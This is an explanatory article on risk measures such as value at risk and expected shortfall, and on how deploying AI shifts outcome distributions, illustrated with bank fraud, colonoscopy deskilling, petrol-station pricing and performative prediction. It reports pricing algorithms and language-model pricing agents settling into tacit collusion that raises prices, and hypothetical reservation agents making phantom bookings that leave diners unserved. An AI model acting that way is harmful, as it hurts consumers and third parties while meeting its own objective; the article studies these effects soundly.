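# Risk assessment when AI systems change the distribution of outcomes

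## What do standard risk measures assume?

Risk assessment means working out, before a decision, what harm it could cause and how likely that harm is. Nuclear engineers, insurers and banks use different tools for this, but with most of them an analyst lists the possible results of a course of action and assigns each a probability. The results and their probabilities together form the outcome distribution. A risk measure turns a distribution of losses into one number, which a manager or regulator can compare with a limit, a price or an amount of money held in reserve.

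Developers and regulators now want such numbers for artificial intelligence (AI) systems. But deploying an AI system can change the distribution of outcomes, because customers, attackers, competitors and other software react to it. How much this undermines the standard measures depends on what they assume.

### Risk as scenarios, likelihoods and consequences

Engineers still use the definition of risk that Kaplan and Garrick, two nuclear safety consultants, gave in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (1981). They say a risk analysis answers three questions about a proposed action, namely what can go wrong, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. Each scenario yields a triplet of a description, a probability and an amount of damage, and the risk is the whole set of triplets. If the analyst sorts the scenarios by damage and adds up their probabilities starting from the worst,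 the result is a risk curve, which gives the probability of at least a given amount of damage.

In an invented example used from here on, a bank lets an AI system approve payments. The only possible harm is that the system approves a fraudulent payment, which costs the bank an amount M and happens with probability p = 0.001 per use. The two triplets are no harm, with probability 0.999 and damage 0, and fraud, with probability 0.001 and damage M. The risk curve is flat at 0.001 for damage up to M and zero beyond it.

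Kaplan and Garrick thought it misleading to define risk as probability times consequence, as people often do. In the example, the product is 0.001M, the same as for a certain loss of 0.001M on every use. A bank could budget for the certain loss, but a single loss of M could close it if M is large enough. Kaplan and Garrick held that one number is not enough to describe risk, and that even one curve is not enough, because the analyst may be unsure where the curve lies. Their full definition of risk is a family of curves, each labeled with the analyst's confidence that the true frequencies lie below it.

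Risk in this sense always belongs to a course of action, including doing nothing. The bank therefore cannot judge whether the risk of its AI system is acceptable without comparing the system's costs, benefits and risks with those of the alternatives, such as keeping human clerks. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos et al., 2025) applies this definition to AI and argues that most published attempts to estimate AI risk are incomplete because they measure what a model is capable of. A capability is a source of harm, but a score for it lacks two parts of the triplet, the likelihood of the harm and its size.

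### Three ways to get one number

Decisions often need a single figure all the same. Write L for the loss from one use of the system. The simplest measure is the expected loss, the average of the possible losses weighted by their probabilities:

E[L] = 0.999 × 0 + 0.001 × M = 0.001M.

Value at risk (VaR) is the loss that is not exceeded with a chosen probability β, such as 99%. Perrier (2025), in *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk*, applies it to business processes with AI components. In symbols:

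VaR(β) = the smallest ℓ for which P(L ≤ ℓ) ≥ β.

In the example, the loss is zero with probability 0.999. This is more than 0.99, so VaR at 99% is 0 however large M is.

Expected shortfall (ES) is the average loss in the worst 1−β share of cases. Many papers call it conditional value at risk, or CVaR. It averages VaR over all the levels above β:

ES(β) = 1/(1−β) × ∫ VaR(u) du, with u running from β to 1.

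The worst 1% of uses has a total probability of 0.01. Fraud accounts for 0.001 of that and harmless uses for the other 0.009, so the average is (0.001 × M + 0.009 × 0)/0.01 = 0.1M. Similarly, for other values of p, ES(99%) = min(p/0.01, 1) × M. ES rises in proportion to p until p reaches 0.01, when fraud makes up all of the worst 1%, and it equals M for any larger p.

The gap between 0 and 0.1M arises because VaR is the minimum loss in the worst cases, while ES is the expected loss in those cases. Acerbi and Tasche (2001), who describe the measures this way in *Expected Shortfall*, thought it strange that financial risk managers so often wanted to know the minimum.

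When losses come in lumps, as here, ES must still average exactly the worst 1−β share of outcomes, which can mean splitting a lump of probability. Acerbi and Tasche (2002), in *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall*, cleared up confusion on this point with a definition that does so, and the integral above is one form of it. Simpler averages based on VaR give the wrong answer in the example. Since VaR is 0, averaging all losses at or above it includes every use and gives 0.001M, a hundred times too small. Averaging only the losses strictly above VaR gives M, ten times too large.

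They also proved that ES never jumps as the level β changes, whereas VaR can. In the example, VaR stays at 0 for every level up to 99.9% and then jumps to M. ES is 0.1M at 99%, 0.2M at 99.5% and M from 99.9% upwards. A bank that reports VaR can therefore make its measured risk appear or disappear by changing the level slightly.

### Coherence

What should any sensible risk measure do? Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999), in *Coherent Measures of Risk*, proposed four properties and called a measure coherent if it has all of them:

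- **Monotonicity:** if one position never loses more than another, whatever happens, its risk is no higher.
- **Subadditivity:** the risk of two positions held together is at most the sum of their separate risks.
- **Positive homogeneity:** doubling a position doubles its risk.
- **Translation invariance:** adding a certain sum of cash to a position lowers its risk by that sum.

VaR is not subadditive, which means that the VaR of combined risks can exceed the sum of their separate VaRs. Suppose eleven banks each use the payment system once, and the outcomes are independent. Each bank has a VaR of 0 at 99%, so the eleven VaRs add up to 0. But the probability of at least one fraud among the eleven uses is 1 − 0.999¹¹, or about 1.09%. Because this is more than 1%, the VaR of the eleven together is M. An insurer that covered all of them and added up their separate VaRs would hold nothing in reserve.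 ES is subadditive here, since the separate figures add up to 1.1M and the combined figure is about 1.01M.

Acerbi and Tasche made the same point about a bank with several branches. If each branch holds capital against its own risk, a regulator who uses VaR can't be sure that the bank as a whole holds enough. They denied that VaR is a risk measure at all, and compared using it to measuring temperature with a barometer. Even if VaR does count as a risk measure, ES is the better measure of extreme loss. ES also equals the highest expected loss over a certain set of distributions, which makes it useful when nobody knows the exact distribution.

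Coherence is a property of the risk measure, though, and doesn't guarantee that the distribution is right. Expected shortfall (ES) satisfies all four coherence axioms, but it still gives a wrong number when it is applied to the wrong distribution.

### A distribution that stays put

People who use these measures to choose between options usually assume that their choice does not change the distribution of outcomes. The assumption is easy to miss because it is implicit in the notation. Kania (2026), in *Coherent Risk from Finite Models*, studies an insurer that covers losses up to an amount d and pays a reinsurer to cover the rest. The insurer picks d to minimise the risk it keeps plus the price of reinsurance. The probability distribution of the loss is the same for every d.

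In the payment example with ES at 99%, keeping losses up to d adds 0.1d to measured risk. If the reinsurer charges k times the expected loss, passing on the rest costs k × 0.001 × (M − d). The insurer should therefore pass everything on when k is below 100 and keep everything when k is above 100. This assumes that p stays at 0.001 whatever the insurer does. If an insurer with nothing at stake grew careless about which banks it covered, p would rise with the share it passed on, and the threshold of 100 would no longer apply.

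Outcome distributions also change for reasons unrelated to the decision. An external shift is a change that would have happened whatever the bank deployed, such as a new method of stealing passwords that is used against every bank in the country. A deployment-induced shift is one the deployment causes, as when fraudsters probe the AI system, learn which payments it lets through and send more of them. If p rises to 0.004, ES at 99% rises to 0.4M under either kind of shift, and the bank's loss records might look the same too. But going back to human clerks could undo the deployment-induced shift and would leave the external one in place.

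The economist Frank Knight wrote in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921) that someone who acts deliberately has to infer both what the future would have been without the action and what the action will change. He added that people do neither very reliably. A standard risk estimate based on past losses describes, at best, the future without the action.

### A distribution that someone knows

The measures also assume that the analyst knows the distribution or can estimate it from data. Knight's book is the usual reference on when this is possible. Knight used "risk" only for cases where the distribution of outcomes in a group of similar instances is known, either by calculation or from past statistics. When a situation is so close to unique that there is no such group, he used the term "uncertainty", which economists now call Knightian uncertainty.

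The distinction rests on three sources of probability. The chance of throwing a six follows from the symmetry of the die. The chance that a house burns down comes from records of many houses. A manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge a factory has no such symmetry or records, and can only make an estimate and judge roughly how good it is. Knight thought the boundaries between these categories were a matter of degree, since nothing is wholly unique and no two houses are exactly alike. A bank can assess a routine payment from records of a million others, much as a fire insurer assesses a house, but in its first month with a new kind of AI system it has few comparable records and must rely more on judgment, as the manufacturer does.

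Knight argued that one can trust past proportions to hold in future only if one judges that the causes left out of the classification are indifferent, meaning that they do not favour one result over another. Wind and faulty wiring may be indifferent causes of fire. But a fraudster who has learned to exploit a payment system favours one result by picking the payments it is likely to approve, so a long record of past payments gives less assurance than a fire record of the same length.

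Kaplan and Garrick, by contrast, treat scarce data as the reason to use probability. They define a frequency as the result of repeated trials, real or imagined, and a probability as a degree of confidence, which an analyst can state about anything. They add that two rational people with the same evidence should arrive at the same probabilities, so the results should not depend on the analyst's preferences.

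The two positions are closer than they sound. Knight agreed that people attach probabilities to unique events and act on them, but he questioned whether those numbers had any basis. The payment example shows why this matters for extreme losses. Suppose the analyst thinks p is equally likely to be 0.0001 or 0.01. ES at 99% is 0.01M in the first case and M in the second. Averaging the two probabilities gives p = 0.00505 and an ES of 0.505M, which is badly wrong whichever value is true. Kaplan and Garrick would keep both curves, which is good advice, but setting a risk limit or an insurance premium eventually requires a single figure.

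For advanced AI, the evidence is thin. Touzet and colleagues point to the lack of historical data, developers' limited understanding of how their models work inside, and the fact that behaviour in a laboratory is a poor guide to behaviour elsewhere. Perrier describes a statistical problem. When a firm puts an AI component into an existing process, a new loss distribution replaces the old one at that step, but the firm's records, however long, come from the old process. The new distribution may have a lower average loss but a small added chance of an extreme failure.

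Even this assumes that the analyst can name the possible events. *Black Swans and Financial Stability* (Barth and Schreft, 2025) reserves the term "black swan" for events that nobody could have known to list, and probability estimates for the listed events do not cover those.

### Estimating the tail when nothing changes

Even if both assumptions hold, so that the distribution is fixed and the bank can collect as many independent records from it as it likes, estimates of extreme loss are still rough. Kania's paper shows how rough they are for a loss of the same form as the payment example, an amount M with probability p and nothing otherwise.

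Kania takes p = 0.005 and ES at β = 97.5%, so the true ES is 0.005/0.025 × M = 0.2M. The estimate replaces p with the share of harmful outcomes in the record. Because the number of harmful outcomes follows a binomial distribution, Kania can calculate the errors exactly. In the table, "typical error" is the square root of the average squared error. The table also includes the expected loss, whose true value is 0.005M, for comparison.

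| Recorded uses | Chance that the record contains no harm | Rise in the ES estimate per recorded harm | Typical error, expected loss | Typical error, ES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 85% | M (the maximum) | 0.012M | 0.359M |
| 128 | 53% | 0.313M | 0.006M | 0.245M |
| 512 | 7.7% | 0.078M | 0.003M | 0.125M |
| 2,048 | 0.0035% | 0.020M | 0.002M | 0.062M |

With 32 recorded outcomes, the estimate is 0 if none of them is harmful and M if at least one is, so it can never equal the true value of 0.2M. With 512, the estimate is almost exactly right on average, but the typical error is still 0.125M, more than half of the true value. Accuracy on average is of limited use to a bank that must set its reserve from a single set of records.

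At 512 records, estimates of expected shortfall (ES) and expected loss both have a typical error of about 62% of the true value, because both depend on the same count of rare events. ES has a larger absolute error because, at this level, it multiplies the estimated probability by 40, which also multiplies the error in that estimate by 40.

VaR can be harder to estimate than ES. In the payment example, at a level of exactly 99.9%, every value from 0 to M is a valid quantile. Acerbi and Tasche show that in such cases the usual sample estimate of VaR does not converge, however large the sample. Here it would keep jumping between 0 and M, while the sample estimate of ES converges to the true value.

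A better estimator would not remove the difficulty, because Kania proves a limit that applies to every method. A system with p = 0.001 has a 37% chance of a harm-free record after 1,000 uses, and that record is identical to the record of a system that never causes harm. ES at 99% is 0.1M for the first system and 0 for the second, so any figure an analyst reports after seeing a harm-free record must be wrong by at least 0.05M for one of them. Kania's bound implies that any method based on 1,000 records will, for some loss distribution between 0 and M, be wrong by almost 0.05M or more at least 27% of the time.

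Kania gives an error bound that holds for every distribution of losses between 0 and M. For ES at 99%, with 95% confidence, the bound is no smaller than M, the largest possible error, until the record passes about 18,400 uses. It falls to 0.05M after some 7.4 million uses. The bound is cautious, and an analyst who knows that the loss is either 0 or M can get a much tighter one.

For the payment system, the same binomial formula gives a typical error of about 0.1M after 1,000 uses, as large as the ES the bank is trying to measure. Cutting the error to a tenth of the true value takes about 100,000 uses. That figure assumes that p stays at 0.001 throughout and that the uses are independent, so a hundred bad approvals caused by one flaw on one afternoon provide little more information than a single record.

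## How does deploying an AI system change its outcomes?

Launching an AI payment system changes the conditions under which a bank gathered its loss records. Fraudsters can probe the software, clerks get less practice at checking payments, regulators may write new rules, and other banks' systems may adjust. Any of these changes can move p, the probability of a fraudulent approval, away from the 0.001 in the records.

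Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) formally define the problem in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*. In the usual model of a program that acts step by step, a policy, π, is the rule by which the program picks its actions. The environment consists of a reward R and transition probabilities P(s′|s, a), which give the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′. Neither depends on the policy. After deployment, other people and programs observe the policy and adapt to it, so the transition probabilities become P_π(s′|s, a), which depend on π. Trivedi and colleagues call such a change in P or R endogenous non-stationarity.

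In the bank's case, a state might be the set of payments waiting for a decision. The payment network can work exactly as before even if the people using it and the payments they send have changed.

The same paper defines the train-test-deploy gap as the systematic difference between a system's performance on historical data and on data shaped by responses to the system. If p is 0.001 in the records and fraudsters push it to 0.004 after the launch, the gap in expected loss is 0.003M per use. A million more records from before the launch would not reveal the gap, because they would only improve the estimate of the old value.

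Both definitions exclude external shifts, but the bank sees only the total change in fraud. The gap can also be favourable, for instance if fraudsters find the new system hard to fool and move to another bank.

Trivedi and colleagues argue that optimising a system to exploit patterns in past data is self-undermining, because the harder the system exploits them, the faster others adapt and the sooner the patterns disappear. This is most plausible when the others lose from the exploitation, as fraudsters do when a fraud filter improves. It is less plausible for a scanner that detects tumours, because tumours do not adapt to it, although the doctors who use it may.

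Two hypothetical cases illustrate how deploying AI systems can change their outcomes. In the first, three competing AI reservation systems in San Francisco make phantom bookings to secure tables for their users. The restaurants' own AI systems respond by overbooking, and pricing algorithms react to demand that does not exist. Fully booked restaurants end up with empty tables while hundreds of people go without dinner, even though every system has met its own objective. In the second, AI diagnosis becomes standard in radiology. Junior doctors learn from the AI's annotations, senior doctors lose practice and catch fewer of its errors, and the AI learns from the diagnoses the doctors confirm.

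The measured cases come from colonoscopy clinics, online arithmetic tests, petrol stations and simulated markets, where the harms are missed polyps, wrong answers or higher fuel prices. They show how deployment changes outcomes when the stakes are moderate. None of them measures catastrophic risk, so they can't be used to estimate the probability of a disaster.

### Users and institutions

Joel Leibo, one of Trivedi's co-authors, explains the restaurant case more simply in his talk *AGI-Complete Evaluation*. A diner in a busy part of London could always have booked many tables and cancelled all but one, but phoning round took too much effort. An AI assistant removes that effort. Restaurants may put up with one customer who does this, but once everyone does it they have to stop taking bookings by phone or charge for cancellations. Probably nobody had noticed that the old arrangement depended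 on the effort of phoning.

A trial with a hundred users would have shown no problem, because both the harm and the restaurants' response depend on how many people use the assistant. Withdrawing the assistant would make phoning tedious again, but everyone, including people who never had an assistant, would still pay the cancellation fee until the restaurants dropped it.

Leibo's main example is social media, which he says affected society with a delay because people first had to change their behaviour. He expects such changes to take months or a few years, and to speed up because each person who changes gives others more reason to follow. Institutions often change more slowly. Trivedi and colleagues mention recruiters who revise their criteria after candidates start adjusting their CVs to screening software, and financial regulators who have repeatedly changed their rules in response to algorithmic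 trading.

Users also react to a system's predictions. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) gives two examples. A platform that predicts a visitor will like a video displays it prominently, which makes the visitor more likely to watch it and the prediction more likely to come true. A traffic service that predicts a quiet road sends drivers there, which makes the road busy and the prediction wrong.

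A platform can make its predictions more accurate by learning what people want or by steering them towards what it has predicted. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner use the term performative power for the extent to which a platform can steer its participants. Click logs alone can't be used to separate learning from steering, because a visitor may click the top video because they wanted to watch it or because it was at the top. To separate the two, the platform can run an experiment in which it shows randomly chosen visitors the same videos in a different order and compares what they watch with what other visitors watch.

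Evidence without such an experiment is hard to interpret. Trivedi and colleagues cite a 2020 study of YouTube by Ribeiro and colleagues, which found that users consistently moved from milder to more extreme content and that recommendations could lead to such content. This shows a change over time, but some of those users might have found the material anyway, and the study's finding about recommendations does not show how many people reached it because of the ranking. If the platform restored its old ranking, clicks that came purely from a video's position should return to their earlier pattern, but tastes that people acquired over months of watching might persist.

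### Skills when the system is off

A bank that plans to return to human clerks if its AI system fails assumes the clerks will be as good as before. Much of the field evidence on this assumption comes from colonoscopy, where AI software marks possible polyps on a screen while a doctor examines the bowel.

The best-known study, by Budzyń and colleagues (2025), covers four Polish centres that introduced AI software for colonoscopy in late 2021. Doctors then used it in some examinations but not others. The study compared only examinations done without AI, 795 from the three months before the software arrived and 648 from the three months after (Zhou, 2025, *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*). The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The share of examinations in which they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a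 drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

This is a before-and-after comparison, so it shows a change over time but doesn't establish the cause. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, lists general trends, a different mix of patients and the season as other possible explanations. Women made up 62% of the earlier group and 55% of the later one. That difference can't explain the fall, because men have more adenomas, so the later group should have had a higher rate. The study also did not report how long the doctors spent looking, which is a more serious gap.

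*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) also objects that two secondary measures did not fall significantly, which is hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill. The objection is weak for the average number of adenomas per examination, which fell from 0.54 to 0.43. That is a drop of about a fifth, the same proportion as in the main result, and it narrowly missed statistical significance. The number of advanced adenomas per examination supports the objection better, since it hardly changed, from 0.062 to 0.063.

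*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens after the software is removed. The study followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after the software's use. The table gives the share of examinations that found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
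|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither the experienced doctors nor the beginners did significantly worse after losing the software than before they had it. The experienced doctors' odds of finding a polyp were 0.93 times their earlier odds (confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12), compared with 0.69 in the Polish study. The two studies measured detection differently, but the Norwegian result suggests that a lasting loss as large as the Polish one is unlikely, though a smaller one is possible. The Norwegian study wasn't randomised either. Every doctor went through the phases in the same order, so growing experience could have hidden some loss, especially among the beginners.

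Pedersen and colleagues suggest that both findings could be right, because the Polish doctors were still using AI in their other examinations and the effect may fade once doctors stop using it. If so, withdrawing the AI would restore the old distribution of outcomes. But the Norwegian study did not measure unaided examinations during the AI phase, so it could not show a decline followed by a recovery.

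A Japanese study by Okumura and colleagues, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), is closer to the Polish situation. One centre put the software in half of its examination rooms, and the researchers compared 2,356 patients from each kind of room over three years. Detection did not decline in the rooms without AI, and doctors who had started with high detection rates improved. The comparison was not randomised, and three years of practice might mask a modest loss. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) points in the opposite direction from the Polish study. It reports better quality measures in later examinations by doctors who had trained with AI, but it compared only six doctors.

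Together, the colonoscopy studies make a large, lasting loss of skill unlikely, but they don't rule out a smaller or temporary one. Even a temporary loss would distort estimates of how much the software helps. Zhou cites a review of 44 randomised trials in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of examinations with AI and 36.7% without. Budzyń and colleagues ask whether part of that difference might exist because exposure to AI had made doctors worse at examinations without it. Suppose, for illustration, that doctors who had never used AI would have found adenomas in 40% of examinations. The benefit of introducing the software would then be 4.7 percentage points instead of 8. Zhou considers it hard to tell whether exposure had this effect without checking each trial's design, including whether the doctors in the comparison group had used AI before.

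Experiments on short tasks give firmer evidence about causes. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave randomly chosen participants an AI assistant for a series of fraction problems, then took it away without warning. In the first experiment, these participants solved 57% of the remaining problems, compared with 74% in a group that never had the assistant. But the researchers had excluded people who solved too few of the early problems, and the assistant may have helped weak participants past that filter. In a second experiment, with a final sample of 585, they screened everyone beforehand without AI. The gap shrank to six percentage points (71% against 77%) but was still statistically significant.

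The second result is a causal effect, since participants were randomly assigned to get the assistant. The effect appeared within minutes of losing the assistant, in a session of about 15 minutes. The comparison group had just worked through eleven problems unaided, so the difference may reflect missed practice more than lost skill. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026), which reviews this experiment and similar ones, notes that they do not establish a durable loss. In one of them, Bastani and colleagues found that unrestricted AI help harmed high-school students' later unaided work in mathematics, while a tutor designed to support their own reasoning largely avoided the harm. The size of the effect therefore depends on how the developer sets up the system.

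Wu, Belem and Fu (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, had people solve logic puzzles before, during and after a period in which they could request AI help. When requests cost less, people asked more often. Those who asked for help did worse afterwards, and predictions from their aided scores overestimated how well they would do alone. Participants chose whether to ask, so some of this may reflect differences between those who asked and those who didn't. Still, a bank that judges its clerks by their error rate with the system on is likely to underestimate their error rate when it is off.

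### Prices that software sets

Pricing algorithms provide the clearest field evidence that a system's effect depends on what others deploy. Sellers' programs may learn to keep prices above the level that competition would produce. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano et al., 2020) demonstrated this in a simulated market. The programs learned by trial and error and could not communicate, but they still settled on high prices because they learned to answer a price cut with temporary cuts of their own, then gradually return to the high price.

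Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, looked for the same effect at German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. No public list showed which stations had bought the software, so they searched for abrupt changes in how often a station changed its price, how fast it responded to competitors, how strongly it reacted to the oil price, and how strongly it reacted to local weather. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these four measures changed within four weeks. About a fifth of stations met this test.

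Simply comparing adopters with other stations would mislead, because a station might buy the software when its local market is already changing. The researchers instead used the share of a brand's stations that had adopted as a sign that head office was encouraging adoption, which makes a station more likely to adopt for reasons unrelated to its local market. Two of the researchers, Clark and Ershov (2023), report in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* that, by this method, adoption raised margins by roughly 15%.

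This is a causal estimate, provided that head office affected a station's margins only through the software. If a brand also changed its supply terms when it adopted the software, the estimate would be biased. But a brand-wide change of terms should also have raised margins at stations without local competitors, and margins there did not rise.

In places with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted the software, and then by almost 40% compared with places where none had. An owner who adopted it alone would therefore have seen no rise in margins and might have wrongly concluded that it had no effect on the market. Where every station adopted it, stations also became quicker to match a competitor's price cut, but no more likely to follow an increase. Clark and Ershov know of no direct evidence that any software firm or petrol brand broke competition law.

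The results for partial adoption suggest that margins might fall again if one station dropped the software. However, those markets had not yet fully adopted it. After full adoption, owners might have learned that high prices can be sustained, and could keep them high by hand.

Evidence from other markets does not always match the German pattern. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) cites work by Brown and MacKay in which faster pricing technology raised prices for all sellers even when only some of them had it. It also cites Musolff's study of price changes on Amazon that are consistent with tacit collusion (coordination without an agreement). That pattern fits the mechanism but does not by itself show that the software caused it.

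Institutions have also reacted. Clark and Ershov count more than 20 lawsuits in 2022 and 2023 against RealPage, a company whose software helps landlords set rents. The plaintiffs claim that the software let landlords coordinate on higher rents. Whatever the courts decide, landlords who adopted it took on a legal risk that could not have appeared in their earlier loss records. Germany's Monopolies Commission, which advises the government, has suggested that companies accused of anticompetitive conduct might have to prove that their algorithms did not contribute to it. An older German rule requiring petrol stations to disclose their prices had already helped pricing algorithms by giving them data to learn from and a way to monitor rivals.

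Newer pricing agents use large language models, which take instructions and market data as text. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) found that such agents reach prices above the competitive level on their own, and that small changes in the wording of their instructions affect how high the prices go. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) tested a harder case, a simulated market in which the cheapest seller wins every customer. Conventional learning algorithms usually end up pricing close to cost in such a market. When the researchers paired seven of them in every combination, 25 of the 28 markets had reached the competitive range after ten million rounds.

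When language-model agents set prices, the prices depended on how the agents were set up. Prices stayed high when both sellers used agents that read the full price history, including the rival's prices, and set one price each round. Prices moved towards the competitive level when both used agents that read a summary and, every 25 rounds, chose a range of prices and a probability for each. In some markets with one agent of each type, one agent held a high price and the other repeatedly undercut it, which could keep both prices above cost.

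Because the researchers controlled everything in these markets, the difference in prices must come from the set-up. But the two versions differ in several ways, so the comparison does not show which feature matters most. Bichler and colleagues conclude that an auditor who examines only the model and its instructions will miss part of what determines prices.

*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) gives a reason to expect less coordination in real markets, where sellers differ. In its model, an agent that cares less about future profit has more to gain from undercutting, which makes high prices harder to sustain. But the mixed markets of Bichler and colleagues show that prices can be high even when agents differ in some ways, so variety among sellers is not a dependable safeguard. A researcher can restart a simulated market, but if the agents were removed from a real one, rivals would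 still remember which prices the others had tolerated.

### Attackers

Unlike diners and doctors, attackers look for a system's failures on purpose. In the bank's old records, a weakness showed up only as often as someone happened to run into it, but after the launch, the rate depends on how quickly attackers find it and how many of them share it. AI can also make attacks easier. Leibo's point about phone calls applies here too, since some defences may have worked only because an attack took a lot of effort.

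A rise in fraud after the launch would not prove that the launch caused it. The bank could compare itself with similar banks that kept their human clerks, which would remove the effect of any new trick used equally against all of them. But if fraudsters move from the other banks to the one with the AI system, fraud falls at those banks, and the comparison overstates how much fraud the launch has added in total. Withdrawing the system would remove its particular weaknesses, but the attackers would keep their methods and could try them on a similar system elsewhere.

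### Outputs that return as inputs

A deployed system can also change its own future inputs. In Trivedi and colleagues' radiology example, doctors confirm the AI's suggestions and the next version is trained on those confirmations. This can distort risk estimates. Suppose 1,000 scans contain 100 tumours and the AI misses 10 of them. Doctors who check carefully catch 6 of the 10, so the records show 96 tumours and an AI miss rate of 6 in 96, or about 6%. Later, doctors who rely on the AI catch only 2, so the records show 92 tumours and a miss rate of 2 in 92, or about 2%. The AI's measured performance has improved, but the number of patients with an undetected tumour has doubled from 4 to 8. If the hospital then trains a new version on these records, the training data will include 8 scans with tumours labelled as healthy.

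Pricing software works in a similar loop. Clark and Ershov describe programs that set a price, observe the sales, and use the result to choose the next price. The developers say most buyers let the programs run without human intervention. A gas station whose program stops trying low prices will collect no new data on how many customers they would attract.

A language model's outputs can also return as context without any retraining. Context is the text that the model reads before it answers. In simulations by Bichler and colleagues, the agents that chose a range of prices every 25 rounds also received their own earlier notes on plans and insights. Those agents moved towards competitive prices when they faced each other, so feeding an agent its own notes does not necessarily push prices up. But two copies of the same model can behave differently because they have different histories, so a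 test of a fresh copy may not predict what a copy with months of notes will do.

An operator can remove the influence of notes by deleting them. To remove the influence of training data, the operator needs an older version of the model or new data that the model did not affect, such as results from biopsies that doctors ordered without seeing the AI's opinion.

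## Why do these changes make risk estimates wrong?

When a bank launches its payment system, outcomes come from a distribution that did not exist during testing. The size of the error this causes in a risk estimate depends on which part of the distribution changes, which risk measure the bank uses, and whether the change is gradual or sudden.

### One distribution for each system

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) introduced the usual notation for this problem. θ stands for a system's settings, such as the weights of a model or the score above which a bank blocks a payment. The distribution map, D(θ), gives the distribution of outcomes that results from deploying the system with settings θ. Ordinary machine learning assumes that D(θ) is the same for every θ.

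Performative risk is the expected loss of a system on the distribution that its own deployment produces:

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ).

Here ℓ(z; θ) is the loss when a system with settings θ handles case z. The settings appear twice because they affect both how the system handles a case and which cases it receives.

In the payment example, suppose that 1% of the payments sent to the bank are fraudulent and that the new system would approve one in ten of them. The probability of a fraudulent approval, p, is then 0.001 per use. After the launch, fraudsters send more of the kind of payment that gets through, so the system approves four in ten fraudulent payments and p rises to 0.004.

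The map leaves out external shifts and past deployments, so the same system must produce the same distribution whenever it is deployed. That is reasonable for fraudsters who adjust within days to whatever filter is running, but not for restaurants that introduce cancellation fees or clerks who fall out of practice, because those changes can outlast the system that caused them. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner mention that researchers have extended the basic framework in many ways.

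### The part that tests miss

Write φ for whatever the bank uses now, such as human clerks, and Risk(θ, D) for the expected loss of system θ on distribution D. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner split performative risk into two parts:

PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))].

The first term is the new system's expected loss on today's payments. The bank can estimate it by running the system on recorded payments, and in the example it is 0.001M. The term in brackets is the change in expected loss that deployment causes, which in the example is the train-test-deploy gap of 0.003M.

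Suppose the bank tests the system on 3,000 current payments and finds no fraudulent approvals. If p were 0.001, the chance of this result would be 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the bank can say with 95% confidence that p is at most 0.001. For payments like those it tested, the bank is right. If p had already been 0.004, the chance of finding no fraudulent approvals would have been about six in a million. The test was therefore strong evidence that p was not 0.004 before the launch, but p is 0.004 afterwards.

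More tests before the launch, or better analysis of them, could not have revealed the change. Suppose two banks have identical systems and payments, but fraudsters will adapt to the launch only at the second. Before the launch, both banks' data come from the same distribution, so no analysis can tell the banks apart. After the launch, expected shortfall (ES) at 99% is 0.1M at the first bank and 0.4M at the second. Any single estimate for both must therefore be wrong by at least 0.15M for one of them. Kania's limits on estimating rare losses become less severe as records accumulate, but this error does not shrink.

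Statisticians would call D(θ) an interventional distribution, meaning the distribution that results from setting θ. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) also treats deploying a model as an intervention. Estimating the effects of deployment from older records requires an extra assumption, for example that fraudsters will respond to this system as they did to a similar one at another bank.

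The two terms can also move in opposite directions. In the cases that Trivedi and colleagues call self-undermining, other people's responses are harmful and strong enough that further tuning improves the test results but makes the deployed system worse. For instance, tuning might cut p in tests from 0.001 to 0.0008 but lead fraudsters to concentrate on one remaining weakness, raising p in use from 0.004 to 0.005. This is mathematically possible, but how often responses are that strong is an empirical question.

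### Retraining and its limits

When the distribution shifts, developers usually retrain the system on the newest data. If repeated retraining converges, it produces a performatively stable system, meaning that no other available system has a lower loss on the distribution this system produces. A performatively optimal system has the lowest performative risk, which is the loss of each system on the distribution that it produces.

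Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues show the difference between a stable forecast and the forecast with the smallest error, using a coin whose bias depends on the forecast. Suppose a forecaster gives heads a probability of 0.5 + θ, and the coin then lands heads with probability 0.6 + 0.2θ. The forecast is stable at θ = 0.125, where it is 62.5% and heads comes up 62.5% of the time. The average squared error is smallest at θ = 0.167, where the forecast is 66.7% but heads comes up only 63.3% of the time.

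The second forecast is less accurate about the probability, but its average error is slightly smaller (0.2333 against 0.2344) because exaggerating makes the coin more predictable. In general, if the probability of heads is 1/2 + μ without any influence, and a forecast of 1/2 + θ raises it by εθ, the stable value of θ is μ/(1−ε) and the optimal value is μ/(1−2ε). The gap between them widens as the influence ε grows.

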